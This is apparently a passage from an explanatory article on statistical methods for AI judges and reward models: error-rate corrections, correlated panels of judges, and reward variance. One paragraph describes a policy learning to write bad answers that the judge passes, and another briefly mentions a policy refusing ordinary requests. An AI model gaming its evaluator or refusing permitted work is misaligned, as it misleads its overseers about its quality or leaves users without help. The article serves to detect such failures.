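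Rare failures are harder to detect. If one output in a thousand has a serious flaw, a random sample needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one flawed output. The developer could ask people to check only the outputs that the judge flags, but this misses any flaw that the judge rewards. A few labels are enough to reveal a large and common failure, such as a policy that refuses ordinary requests, but the fourth premise is much weaker for subtle or rare failures.

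### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Instead of correcting the judge's average, a developer can estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for imperfect tests. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. Then

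true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If an AI judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 66% of all answers, then the true share of good answers is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. The human labels are used only to estimate how often the judge fails good answers and passes bad ones.

This method often makes worse use of labels than counting how many outputs people pass. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the method to help. At 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for it to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

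Lee and colleagues' correction is closely related to prediction-powered inference. By their variance formula, each human label combined with unlimited judge verdicts is worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, which is more than one only if ρ² exceeds one half. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. With such a judge, the correction never beats using the human labels alone, whereas prediction-powered inference with the best weight never does worse than using them alone.

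The error-rate method has the advantage that it can reuse old labels. Suppose a developer collected labels when people would have passed 50% of the outputs. The judge above would have passed 60%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 10 points. If the policy later improves so that people would pass 90% of its outputs, the judge passes 84%, and subtracting the same 10 points gives 74%. The error-rate formula correctly gives 90%.

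But this works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and training can change them by teaching the policy to write bad answers that the judge passes. Suppose the true rate of good answers has stayed at 50%, but the judge now fails only 40% of bad answers instead of 70%. It passes 75% of all answers, and the formula with the old error rates also estimates that 75% are good, so the developer would see a large improvement where there was none. People have to label the policy's current outputs to notice that it has begun to exploit the judge.

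*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of a judge's error rates to certify that a model fails less often than a set limit. The test allows for uncertainty in those estimates, so it wrongly certifies a model only about 5% of the time. Prediction-powered methods were usually better at identifying models whose failure rates were below the limit. A version of the test that used the judge's exact error rates did considerably better than either.

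Knowing the judge's error rates exactly is so valuable because it removes the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) on how much the judge can reduce variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that precision then keeps improving as the judge grades more outputs. With ρ² = 0.5 and 50 judge verdicts for every human label, the variance falls by a factor of 26. However, a small mistake in the assumed rates causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of those. If the developer believes the judge also flags 5% of safe outputs, but it really flags 6%, the estimated share of unsafe outputs is about 3.2%.

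Shen and colleagues use the available human labels to estimate a plausible range for each error rate, and keep the estimates within it. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no such range. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, roughly the same reduction as adding 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

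### Panels of judges

AI judges share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This matters when a developer has very few human labels and relies on agreement among several judges. Researchers express the lost information in effective votes, the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the group.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Because the judges shared many errors, their nine votes amounted to 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent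 panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views, since people often disagreed about these sentences too. However, a test on RewardBench comparisons also gave only about two effective votes.

Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, so independence alone isn't a good reason to add a judge.

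A panel of AI judges can still be worthwhile when its members make similar errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for e-commerce, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

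Shared errors also distort statistical tests. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs of outputs, the 1,000 votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

Each additional judge also makes it harder to learn from human labels how to interpret the votes. Seven judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts can produce 128 patterns, and 200 labels can't show reliably how often people pass the outputs that receive each pattern. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found that simpler ways of combining the judges had lower error than a table with a separate estimate for each pattern in 16 of 20 tests on real data, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

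### Does accuracy predict usefulness in training?

Developers also use small labeled sets to choose which reward model to train with, usually by picking the one that matches the most labels, but that model may not produce the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training.

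*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed as a better test of reward models. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, which keeps them separate from the benchmarks used to evaluate trained policies. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two. Other prompts have several right answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. On these, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench.

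The new scores were a good guide to how well a reward model would choose the best of n outputs, but they were less reliable for reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the two came from different lineages of language model, so a developer can't simply pick the top-ranked reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often:

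| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, and model B gets one wrong. But A's scores are so close together that training barely favors one answer over another. Under the approximation Ye and Benton used for a single training step, true quality initially rises about 28 times as fast with B as with A.

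Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores on a policy's own outputs the reward variance. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while a very inaccurate one improves it much faster. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

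Multiplying all of A's scores by 30 would fix the problem in the example, and developers routinely rescale rewards. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model's scores differ mainly among outputs that the policy seldom writes. A reward model that separates gibberish from competent prose, but hardly distinguishes one competent summary from another, could train a weak policy well and a skilled one very slowly. A large variance isn't enough either, because if a reward model strongly favors the wrong outputs, the policy will learn them faster.

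A developer therefore has to test a reward model on the outputs of the policy it will train. Ye and Benton's advantage correlation does this, but like any correlation it stays the same if the gaps between scores all shrink by the same factor. The developer has to measure the reward variance separately, which takes no human labels.
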